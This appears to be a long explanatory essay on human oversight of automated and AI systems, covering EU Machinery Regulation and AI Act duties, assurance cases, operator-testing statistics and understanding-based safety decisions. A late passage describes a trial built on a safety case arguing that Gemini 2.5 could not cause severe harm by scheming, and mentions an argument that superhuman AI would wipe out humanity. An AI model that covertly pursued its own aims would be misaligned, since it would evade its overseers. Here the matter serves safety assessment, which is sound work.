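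The regulation does not define "self-evolving". Many detectors learn from pictures before sale and never change afterwards, so a manufacturer could argue that their behaviour no longer evolves. The rules on risk assessment partly support this reading, because they refer to the "intended evolution" of a machine's behaviour after it goes on sale. But an operator may find a neural network that has stopped learning as hard to predict as one that is still learning, so this narrow reading would exclude many of the machines for which the clause is most needed.

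### Instructions, warnings and outside checks

The Machinery Regulation requires manufacturers to first remove hazards through design, then add protective measures, and only then tell users about the remaining risks and any training they need. It also requires control systems to prevent foreseeable human errors from creating a hazard.

The information needed to control a machine must be unambiguous and easy to understand, and must not overload the operator. Warnings should preferably use symbols, and any words must be in a language that users easily understand. The instructions must cover the machine's intended use, known kinds of misuse, the remaining risks, what to do after a breakdown and, if necessary, how to train operators. The ergonomic principles also include avoiding monitoring that requires long periods of concentration, which Bainbridge had identified as a weakness of automated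 plants.

A self-evolving machine must also allow the recording of data on how its safety software makes decisions. The data must be kept for a year and may be used only to show a national authority that the machine complies. The regulation gives operators no right to this data, even if they want to know why a robot nearly hit them.

For most machines, nobody outside the company checks compliance before sale. The manufacturer assesses the risks, signs a declaration of conformity and applies the CE mark. But manufacturers of self-evolving safety systems that use machine learning must involve a notified body, an independent organisation that EU countries designate to assess products. The notified body can examine a sample design, approve the company's whole quality system or examine each machine individually.

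If the learned system is built into a larger machine, the notified body has to assess only the learned system. Often, therefore, only the manufacturer will judge whether the machine's messages are understandable. Annex III does not require the manufacturer to test this with operators, whereas the FDA expects medical device manufacturers to test critical tasks with representative users.

If "self-evolving" excludes frozen networks, a company that sells one separately as a device for detecting people could certify it without a notified body, but only by following official standards that cover every relevant requirement. A company that builds the same network into its own robot might avoid outside assessment even without following those standards.

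### What the AI Act requires of providers and deployers

The AI Act divides its duties between the provider, which develops a system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. A hospital or factory that uses a system is a deployer, and it usually employs the nurse or technician who supervises the system. A system counts as high-risk if it is a safety component of certain products that need outside assessment, or if it serves a listed sensitive purpose, such as recruitment. *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, sets out the amendments made by the Digital Omnibus, which left Articles 13, 14 and 26 unchanged.

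Article 13 of the AI Act requires providers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state the system's purpose, its tested accuracy, and the known or foreseeable circumstances that could reduce that accuracy or create risks. They must also describe any features that help explain the system's output.

Article 14 requires providers to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the provider must enable overseers to:

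- understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system in a safe state

Overseers must be aware of automation bias, but the provider does not have to show that they can resist it. This matters because wrong suggestions misled even very experienced radiologists in the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues.

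According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need. Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk. The provider can fit a stop button, but the authority to use it has to come from the deployer, and a supervisor who expects a reprimand for halting production does not have that authority.

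Article 4, on "AI literacy", applies more widely and has been in force since February 2025. It originally required companies to do their best to ensure that staff who work with AI understood it well enough. The Omnibus, officially *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), now requires companies only to take measures to support the development of that knowledge. They need not guarantee "any specific level" of literacy in any individual. Lawmakers reasoned that a strict duty would not suit every company and would burden small ones in particular.

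### Dates and scope after the Omnibus

The Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would have linked the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of standards or other support. The final law sets fixed dates instead, so the rules will start even if the standards are late again.

| Date | What starts to apply |
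|---|---|
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation, including the clause on planned actions |
| 2 December 2027 | Articles 13, 14 and 26 for systems with a listed sensitive purpose |
| 2 August 2028 | Articles 13, 14 and 26 for AI in products still directly under the AI Act, such as medical devices |
| By 2 August 2028 | AI requirements that the Commission must add to the Machinery Regulation |

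A company that sells the first unit of a high-risk medical AI system before August 2028 can keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements, as long as it does not significantly change the design. Systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

The AI Act originally applied directly to high-risk AI in machinery. Manufacturers would have had to follow two overlapping laws, so the Omnibus moved machinery to a list of products regulated mainly under their own sector's laws. The Commission must now add requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation that reflect Articles 8 to 15 of the AI Act, including those on transparency (Article 13) and human oversight (Article 14). It must also carry over the rules on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents.

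*What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* describes this protection as relocated rather than dropped, which is true of manufacturers' duties. But the Commission does not have to carry over Article 26, so a factory that uses a high-risk robot will have no duty under the AI Act to give the robot's supervisor competence, authority and support. Read literally, the new scope rule also exempts such systems from the literacy duty. Separate EU directives on workplace safety still require employers to train workers who use machines, but they were not written with AI oversight in mind.

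Aviation was already on the list of sectors with their own rules. The Omnibus extends the Commission's duty to take Articles 8 to 15 into account when it makes aviation rules about AI safety components, which is the background to EASA's draft specifications. This duty is looser than the arrangement for machinery, where the new requirements must give a level of protection consistent with the AI Act and apply by a fixed date.

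### A factory robot under both laws

Suppose a factory has 20 mobile robots that carry parts along aisles shared with workers. Each robot uses a neural network to detect obstacles and a separate learning program to plan its route. Assume that both count as self-evolving.

The Machinery Regulation requires autonomous mobile robots to work in a protected enclosure, to carry devices that detect people and obstacles, or both. Robots that share factory aisles with people need the detection devices. The robots also need a remote supervisor, who does not have to watch continuously but must be able to get a "complete and accurate view" of each robot's operation and movement. The system must alert the supervisor to dangerous situations that need intervention, and a robot must not be able to operate when the supervisory function is off.

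| What people need to know | Machinery Regulation from January 2027 | Articles 13 and 14, once the Commission adapts them for machinery |
|---|---|---|
| Where the robot may go | Instructions specify its travel area, working areas and danger zones | Instructions state its intended purpose |
| What it will do next | The robot communicates its planned actions, with reasons as an example | No specific duty |
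| When the detector may fail | Instructions describe the remaining risks | Instructions give its tested accuracy and the conditions that reduce it, such as glare or a worker kneeling |
| How far to rely on it | No specific duty | Supervisors can stay aware of automation bias |
| How to intervene | The supervisor can stop it, start it or send it to a safe position | Supervisors can override its output or stop it safely |

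The two sets of requirements cover different parts of the robot. The detector is a safety component, so the AI Act's requirements would apply to it. The route planner is probably not one, if it only shortens journeys and its failure would not endanger anyone. But the planner determines where the robot goes next, so it is the main source of the information the machinery clause covers.

A status message can be much more useful if it includes a short reason. Suppose a mechanic wants to reach under a robot that is standing still. The mechanic learns almost nothing from the message "Stopped", but "Stopped for person, will restart when clear" is a warning to switch the robot off first.

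Messages cannot replace the detector, however. A robot moving at 1.5 metres a second travels three metres while a worker spends two seconds reading its screen. The supervisor is no better placed to prevent a collision. If each robot meets a person 200 times a shift, a fleet of 20 has 4,000 encounters, and a detector that misses one person in 200,000 will miss somebody about once every 50 shifts. The supervisor would have to notice that one case and press stop within a second or two, so the manufacturer should claim no credit for operator action in preventing collisions.

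The two laws also differ on how far people should be able to override the machine. Article 14 requires that overseers can override a system's output where appropriate. Under the Machinery Regulation, the robot must carry out its safety functions by itself even when the supervisor gives it an order. A supervisor who sees a person in an aisle the detector reports as clear can safely stop the robot, but ordering it to drive on because they think a reported person isn't there could kill someone. The Commission could reconcile the two laws by allowing the supervisor to override the detector only to stop the robot, since Article 14 requires only powers that are appropriate and proportionate.

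### Standards that are still missing

EU product laws usually set goals and leave the methods to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A product that follows a standard listed in the EU's Official Journal is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. A joint committee of two of these bodies, CEN and CENELEC, has been drafting a standard on logging, transparency and human oversight for the AI Act. In July 2026 the Omnibus cited delays in the standards as a reason for postponing the high-risk rules.

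*Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, an article from EUROGIP, a French body concerned with occupational risks, reports that harmonised standards on AI under that regulation are not yet available. The AI Act's standards are not available yet either, but once they are, manufacturers can use them for the AI requirements until the machinery standards are ready.

Certifico, an Italian technical site, lists general standards for the ergonomics section as a whole, covering risk assessment, physical effort and ergonomic design. All are older than the clause on planned actions. They can help a manufacturer set the height of a screen, but they include no test of whether an operator understands why a robot turns left.

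The requirements will apply even without matching standards. Taylor Wessing (2026), a law firm, advises manufacturers to base their risk assessments on current technical standards in the meantime, and also to consider the state of science and technology if they want to avoid liability. A robot manufacturer following that advice would have good reason to consult the research on transparency displays and to test its messages on operators, though no standard yet requires either.

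### Enabling people to understand, and blaming them when they do not

Neither law specifies how to measure operators' understanding. A provider must "enable" overseers to grasp a system's limits, and could argue that a clear manual and a training video do so. The deployer must choose competent people, but Article 26 does not specify an examination or a pass mark. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, says that companies asked to document human oversight often point to an organisational chart and assume that is enough. A chart shows who is responsible for oversight, but not whether that person could recognise a wrong output.

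Ben Green, who studies algorithms and public policy at the University of Michigan, made a broader criticism in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which surveyed 41 such policies. Green argued that people often cannot do the oversight these policies expect, and that the promise of oversight makes faulty systems look acceptable. The medical experiments support the first claim, at least for people who have no independent way to check the AI's advice.

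Article 14 of the AI Act requires that people can oversee high-risk systems "effectively", which can be read as a standard for results. Article 9 also requires providers to test these systems against metrics and thresholds set in advance. An authority could read the two articles together and ask for evidence that representative overseers catch wrong outputs. That reading is reasonable, but neither article requires it, so a provider might set thresholds for the system and none for the person overseeing it.

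Defenders can also argue, as with EASA's objectives, that no single threshold would suit every use, since the AI Act covers both recruitment software and medical devices. That is a good reason to put the measures into standards for particular products, but it helps little while those standards are missing.

The objection about blame is that naming an overseer gives everyone else somebody to hold responsible. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called such a person a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 paper of that title. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The person nearest an automated system may similarly take the blame for what happened, despite having had little control over it, and so protect the technology and its makers. One of Elish's examples was Three Mile Island.

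Both laws place the duties on companies. The AI Act does not penalise an individual overseer for missing an error, and Article 26 makes the employer responsible for choosing and supporting that person. The Machinery Regulation goes further and does not let a manufacturer excuse a hazardous design by blaming a mistake it should have foreseen. These rules protect overseers, but they do not prevent an employer from disciplining them or a prosecutor from bringing charges under other laws, as happened to the McCain's chief petty officer.

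The omission of Article 26 weakens this defence for machinery. If a robot injures someone, the manufacturer may be able to show that it enabled the supervisor to understand and stop the machine, but the AI Act will not require the factory to show that it gave the supervisor the time and authority to do so. The Commission could partly close this gap when it writes the new machinery requirements. It could require manufacturers to test whether representative operators can predict what the machine will do and recognise when the detector is wrong, and to state in the instructions how much training those operators had received. A factory that trained its own staff less would then have no grounds to expect the same results.

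## Operator understanding as a claim in an assurance case

A company that has tested its operators still has to explain why the results justify relying on those operators. An assurance case sets out that reasoning so that others can check it. British nuclear sites need one to operate, and England's National Health Service (NHS) asks for one before it uses clinical software. Most claims in an assurance case concern equipment, but a company can also claim that an operator will recognise a fault and respond in time, and defend that claim in the same way.

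### Claims, arguments, evidence and defeaters

Inspectors at the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), Britain's nuclear regulator, look for a trail from claims, through arguments, to evidence. According to their guide, *Safety cases*, a claim might be that nuclear fuel keeps its radioactive products contained in normal operation and in foreseeable faults. The evidence could include calculations, experiments, operating records or data on how people perform.

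The argument is the reason for thinking that the evidence supports the claim. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a bridge between the two. The argument is easy to leave out. For example, "every sailor on the bridge is qualified" supports "the crew can recover the steering" only if the qualification tests recovering the steering, which it did not on the USS John S. McCain.

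Engineers usually divide a large claim into subclaims until each is small enough to support with evidence. Some draw the result as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation, which has separate symbols for claims, reasoning, evidence and context. ONR does not insist on any notation.

A defeater is a reason why a claim might be false or why the evidence might not support it. The writer of the case can answer a defeater with more evidence, change the design to remove it, or record it as a remaining doubt. In Assurance 2.0, a method Bloomfield developed with the computer scientist John Rushby, the writer searches for defeaters while writing the case.

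An assurance case can become a defence of a decision already made if nobody looks for evidence against its claims. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod was lost over Afghanistan with 14 people aboard. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the independent review, criticised safety cases that argue that an aircraft is safe instead of examining what might make it unsafe. Staff at the Nimrod's base did not know that the original safety case existed, and it was fully accessible from only one computer terminal, at an office of the manufacturer. The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) reproduces these criticisms for its inspectors, and adds a warning from Tim Kelly of the University of York that colourful argument diagrams can make people overconfident. ONR's own list of symptoms of a poor case includes poorly supported claims that operators will act correctly and in time.

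### Arguing that a model is interpretable enough

*An Assurance Case Pattern for the Interpretability of Machine Learning* (Ward and Habli, 2020) offers a reusable argument for one part of operator understanding, the interpretability of a model. A model is interpretable if people can understand how it works or why it produced a particular output. The pattern's main claim is that a model is sufficiently interpretable in its intended context, and the engineer fills in the model, the kind of interpretability and the context.

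The engineer starts by asking why anyone needs to interpret the model. Ward's *Interpretability requirements* gives the examples of a project in which people must explain accidents afterwards for legal reasons, and another in which an accident is unacceptable, so people must be able to predict the model's behaviour.

The main claim then rests on subclaims about the method, context and format of the explanation. The method must supply the right kind of information. For example, a list of the inputs that influenced one decision cannot show that people understand the model as a whole. The explanation must also be faithful, meaning that it describes what the model actually does. Ward and Habli want evidence of faithfulness as well as user satisfaction, because a convincing explanation can be wrong. Even an explanation that closely matches a model's outputs can mislead. It may not capture causes,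 a very different explanation may match equally well, and a small change in the input may change the explanation greatly.

Context covers the audience, the time and the setting. A doctor may need an explanation for every prediction a diagnostic tool makes, while a self-driving car's behavior may need to be explained only after an incident. An explanation that engineers can produce in their office does not help a doctor who cannot get it in the clinic. Finally, the explanation has to be in a format that the audience can understand.

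Ward and Habli apply the pattern to a DeepMind system that diagnoses eye disease. One neural network turns a scan of the retina into a map of its tissues, and another uses the map to suggest a diagnosis and a referral. Clinicians see the map alongside the diagnosis. Ward and Habli argue that this makes the system's logic transparent, because clinicians work through similar steps themselves. The map is a faithful account because the system uses it to reach the diagnosis, although nobody can follow the calculations inside either network.

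This is a good argument that clinicians can check the map against the scan. It is weaker for the diagnosis, since the second network could misread a correct map. The only evidence that clinicians understand the system is that its steps resemble theirs. A stronger case would add a subclaim that clinicians who see the map reject wrong diagnoses, and support it with a test. *Ethical Assurance* (2021), which discusses the pattern, quotes a rule that interpretability requirements "must be clearly linked to safety outcomes", which would require this addition. Ward and Habli left it to future work to find out whether practitioners could use the pattern.

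### Explanations in NHS safety documents

Two NHS standards govern the safety of health software. DCB0129 applies to manufacturers and DCB0160 to the organisations that use their products. Both require a hazard log, which lists what could go wrong and what controls it, and a clinical safety case. Neither specifies how to document the reasoning of a machine-learning model.

*Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety* (Gigiu, 2025), by a nurse and independent researcher, proposes the Explainability-Enabled Clinical Safety Framework to fill that gap. The framework adds evidence from explanations to the existing documents at five checkpoints.

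| Checkpoint | Evidence from explanations | Where it goes |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying hazards | Which inputs the model relies on most, and signs of bias | Hazard log |
| Validation | Whether explanations of individual predictions make clinical sense | Risk management file |
| Clinical evaluation | Whether clinicians can use and interpret the explanations | Clinical evaluation report |
| Controlling risks | Links between the model's reasoning, the hazards and their controls | Clinical safety case |
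| After release | Whether the explanations change over time | Surveillance reports |

Gigiu illustrates the framework with a simulated warning system for sepsis. An analysis of the whole model shows that it gives too much weight to age and white blood cell count and too little to breathing rate and lactate, a substance in the blood that can indicate sepsis. The model might therefore miss patients whose illness looks unusual, so the developers record a hazard and retrain the model. They then check explanations of individual predictions and add them to the safety case. After release, they audit the explanations regularly for signs that the model's reasoning has changed.

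The most convincing part of the example is the discovery of the hazard before the model reaches a patient. The benefit to a nurse responding to an alarm is more doubtful, given the experiments on clinicians. The clinical evaluation checkpoint is the natural place to test that benefit, but Gigiu does not specify how many wrong alarms or missed cases the clinicians should catch.

Explanation methods can also give different results when someone repeats the analysis with different samples. Gigiu recommends measuring this instability and treats explanations as "corroborative rather than conclusive", alongside tests of performance, bias and safety. Nobody has yet tried the framework in a working NHS service.

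### A worked case: the frozen temperature sensor

Suppose a chemical plant makes resin in batches. The reaction gives off heat, and an automatic controller keeps the mixture at 80°C by adjusting the flow of cooling water. If the temperature sensor's reading sticks at 80°C, no alarm sounds, and the controller leaves the cooling valve where it is while the mixture warms by 4°C a minute. Above 120°C, even full cooling cannot stop the reaction, so the operator has ten minutes to intervene.

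The claim is that when the sensor's reading freezes, the operator on duty will take over and restore cooling in time in at least 99 cases out of 100. The operator can detect the fault because the pressure in the reactor and the temperature of the water leaving it both rise while the sensor's reading stays steady.

| Subclaim | Time allowed | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The other instruments visibly show the fault | 2 minutes | Engineers freeze the sensor's signal while heating a harmless liquid in the reactor, and record the other readings |
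| The operator notices that the readings disagree | 3 minutes | Simulator sessions with a normal workload, long quiet periods and no warning of the fault |
| The operator works out that the temperature sensor is wrong | 1 minute | In separate sessions, testers pause the simulator and ask what the real temperature is doing; sometimes the pressure gauge is the faulty instrument |
| The operator takes manual control and opens the valve | 1 minute | Timed trials on the real control panel |
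| Full cooling stops the rise | 2 minutes | Calculations, confirmed by tests before the plant opens |

The argument is that these steps are enough if they all succeed, and that together they take nine of the ten minutes. It must also account for how failures accumulate. If operators fail each of their three steps once in 100 attempts and the failures are independent, the chance that at least one step fails is 1 − 0.99³, or about 3 per cent. Evidence of 99 per cent success at each step would therefore not support the main claim. The plant should count successes over the whole sequence and use the results for each step to find where operators go wrong.

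One defeater is that operators expect trouble in a simulator. On a real night shift, an operator may not have seen a frozen sensor for years, or ever. The plant can weaken this defeater by running long sessions in which usually nothing happens, and by counting only each operator's first encounter with the fault. It cannot remove the defeater, because operators still know they are in a simulator.

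Another defeater is that one fault could freeze all the readings. If the temperature sensor, pressure gauge and water thermometer send their signals through one electronic module and it fails, the screen will show a steady and apparently healthy reactor. Even perfect operators would fail every time, and further trials with the original fault would never reveal the shared module. The engineers have to trace the wiring and, if the instruments share a module, route their signals separately or withdraw the claim.

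### What a test of operators can show

If operators fail at a rate *p*, the chance that *n* independent trials all succeed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the failure rate at which that chance falls to 5 per cent:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For 15 successful trials this gives about 18 per cent. For larger tests, 3 divided by the number of trials is a good approximation.

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
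|---|---|
| 15 | about 18% |
| 24 | about 12% |
| 30 | about 9.5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| about 30,000 | one in 10,000 |

The resin plant therefore needs 299 trials without a failure to support its claim. If one operator fails, it needs 473 trials in total, with no further failures. If the plant employs 24 operators, it gets only 24 useful trials, because each operator can meet the frozen sensor for the first time only once. Even if none of them fails, the upper bound on the failure probability is about 12 per cent. Repeating the test with the same people adds much less, because they now know what the fault looks like. Operators from other plants could take part, but the plant would have to argue that their results apply to its own staff.

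If each trial takes two hours, the 30,000 trials needed for a rate of one in 10,000 would keep one simulator running day and night for almost seven years.

Small tests are much better at finding common problems than at proving that problems are rare. If a confusing label misleads one user in ten, the chance that it misleads at least one of 15 participants is 1 − 0.9¹⁵, or 79 per cent. With 30 participants, the chance is 96 per cent. The FDA's customary minimum of 15 users per group is therefore sensible for finding design faults. However, a label that misleads one user in 100 has only a 14 per cent chance of misleading anyone in a group of 15.

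### What carries the argument when testing cannot

If the resin plant can show only that its operators fail no more than 12 per cent of the time, it should claim credit for operator action as reducing risk by a factor of about eight, and the design has to provide the rest of the required reduction.

The most reliable solution is to remove the hazard. ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), a draft for consultation, calls a design inherently safe if it eliminates a hazard or ensures that the harm cannot happen. The resin plant might use a more dilute mixture that could not reach 120 degrees even without cooling. A frozen sensor would then spoil a batch but endanger nobody, and the plant would no longer need the claim about its operators.

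If the chemistry does not allow this, the plant can add an independent barrier. It could install an automatic device, with its own sensor and its own cooling valve, that starts full cooling at 100 degrees. Suppose the controller's sensor freezes once every ten years and the automatic device fails once in 1,000 times. Using the operators' upper bound of 12 per cent, the expected rate of runaway reactions is

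0.1 × 0.12 × 0.001 = 0.000012 a year

or about one in 83,000 years. With the operators alone it would be one in 83 years. The automatic device therefore provides most of the protection, and its reliability is easier to test. A manufacturer can run 3,000 trials on a test rig, and the device will not learn to expect the fault or lose concentration. The trials still have to include the dirt, heat and power cuts that the device will meet in service, and a design error could make every copy fail in the same conditions.

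Multiplying these figures is valid only if the barriers are independent, which they would not be if the device shared the operator's cooling valve. Engineers can check for independence by inspecting the design, and that inspection is often better evidence than a very small calculated probability. ONR's *Fundamental Principles of safety assessment* (2023) tells inspectors that meeting numerical risk criteria is not enough to show that a plant is safe.

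### Whether the people who approve the system understand it

The person who decides whether an assurance case is good enough may understand it less well than the engineers who wrote it. One of ONR's fundamental principles is that organisations responsible for nuclear sites "must demonstrate effective understanding and control of the hazards". They must be able to judge information they buy from others, which ONR calls being an "intelligent customer". The 2026 draft keeps the principle with minor wording changes.

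Bloomfield extends the principle from organisations to decision-makers, who should understand the risks well enough to make a valid choice and accept responsibility for it. Safety cases were originally a way to show this understanding, but Bloomfield argues that producing the document is in danger of becoming the purpose. Conventional cases record claims and evidence but not what anyone understands. Bloomfield proposes two further documents to correct this.

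The Understanding Basis is a structured argument that the available understanding is sufficient for a particular decision. It identifies the evidence that ties the case to reality, the simplifications in the case, and what would change the conclusion. Bloomfield borrows the philosopher Catherine Elgin's idea that a simplification can be false but "true enough" for its purpose. For instance, the resin plant's case treats the mixture as having a single temperature. The operator's spare minute equals a margin of only 4 degrees, so the simplification is acceptable if the centre of the reactor is 2 degrees hotter than the mixture at the sensor, but not if it is 10 degrees hotter.

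In a Personal Understanding Statement, a person sets out what they understand, the evidence that they understand it, and their remaining doubts. The resin plant's manager might state that they can explain why the automatic device does not depend on the controller's sensor, but that they do not know whether operators detect the fault more slowly at night. Colleagues can then question the manager on both points.

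Because of the illusion of explanatory depth, a signed statement of confidence would be weak evidence of understanding. Bloomfield therefore suggests tasks that slow reviewers down and expose gaps. Reviewers might retell a formal argument as a plain narrative, look for the flaw in a plausible computer-generated analysis, or defend the case without software to help them. The paper describes this as preliminary work and reports no trial of the two documents.

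### The extension to frontier AI

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, August 2026) develops the proposal for decisions about the most capable AI models. Safety cases for such models are hard to write. Lee and colleagues point out that developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training it, and that a supplier may update the model without telling the company that uses it. After such an update, the approved case may no longer describe the system in use.

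In Barrett and colleagues' method, the decision-maker has to understand the safety argument, the system in its surroundings, the consequences of the decision, and why this is the right decision to be making. For each of these, the decision-maker shows that they can reason about it, explain it, predict the effect of changes, challenge it, and say how it might need revising. They also list what they do not understand and state whether the decision depends on it. If it does not, they can ignore the gap. Otherwise, they must close the gap, justify relying on someone who does understand, or not make the decision.

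A team of four tried the method for 12 weeks, with support from a team leader and the method's developer. They played safety experts and decision-makers at RobotCorp, a fictional company that makes robots to work alongside people. Its chief executive wanted an AI agent based on Google's Gemini 2.5 to write software for the robots. The team started from a published safety case in which Google DeepMind argued that the model was incapable of causing severe harm by scheming (covertly pursuing its own aims).

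That case relied on Google's own arrangements for overseeing the model, which a customer does not get with the software. It also concerned much larger harms than the $10 million RobotCorp was prepared to risk. The team changed the question from whether to deploy the agent to whether to invest in more controls and evidence, so that the company could decide about deployment later. They listed 18 defeaters, most of them still open. One was that nobody had derived the main claim's target of one in 10,000.

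The team also designed tests for the decision-maker. In one, an expert prepares six secret changes to the situation, such as a customer that will accept only a tenth of the agreed loss, and the decision-maker predicts how each would affect the case. Five good predictions are enough to pass. In another, the decision-maker must find every error that an expert has planted in an analysis of the system. Nobody has yet taken these tests, so the pass marks are untested. Someone who predicts correctly 70 per cent of the time would have a 42 per cent chance of passing the first test, so a pass would be weak evidence of understanding.

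The trial shows that a small team can produce the documents and that producing them can change the team's plans. The team members also found gaps in their understanding of a case they had helped write. The trial does not show that the method leads to better decisions, because the company was invented, the people who developed the method also judged it, and no other team worked on the same problem with an ordinary safety case.

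A chief executive may rely on a chief technology officer, who relies on the head of research, who relies on the safety engineers. Barrett and colleagues do not settle what would justify relying on other people's understanding in this way. At a minimum, the chief executive should be able to say what would follow if the engineers were wrong, even without being able to repeat their analysis.

They also sketched how the method would apply to Yudkowsky and Soares's argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superhuman AI would wipe out humanity. No such system exists to test, so a case about it must depend much more on theory and indirect evidence. The method can show which assumptions the argument depends on, but it cannot provide the missing observations.

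### When software writes the case

AI can now draft claims, arguments and whole safety cases. Bloomfield worked on a project for DARPA, the US defence research agency, that built a tool to assemble cases automatically from reusable theories. The expected benefits included faster work, fewer errors and less unnecessary variation between cases, which would make them easier to review.

Bloomfield also lists defeaters for these benefits. A generated argument may be plausible but wrong in ways reviewers find hard to detect. Some fields may have no suitable theories to reuse, and checking a theory may take as much understanding as checking the case itself. Reviewers who receive a finished argument may miss the discussions that would have led them to understand it. The case may be consistent but have little to do with how the plant operates. Bloomfield fears that organisations will accumulate "epistemic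 debt", a term used in research on AI-assisted programming when a system grows faster than people's understanding of it.

ONR's current guide and its 2026 draft both allow AI in safety cases. The owner must check that the material suits its purpose, and the case should disclose significant uses of AI. Disclosure helps an inspector decide where to look more closely, but it does not show that the owner understood what the AI wrote.

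Banning AI would not solve the problem either. Haddon-Cave's review described safety cases that outside consultants had produced in bulk, sometimes without ever seeing the aircraft. A busy manager could likewise ask a chatbot to write a Personal Understanding Statement. Understanding would be harder to fake under live questioning, provided the questioner knows the system and the manager has no software to help.

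An experiment could measure how much understanding reviewers lose when a case is generated for them. Researchers would give some reviewers a finished case, have others build one for the same system, plant the same errors in both, and count how many each group found. Neither Bloomfield's paper nor the RobotCorp trial included such a comparison. For the resin plant, a good planted error would be a wiring diagram in which all three instruments share one electronic module. A reviewer who understands why the operator can detect a frozen sensor should see at once that this diagram invalidates the claim, however well the case describes the operators' training.
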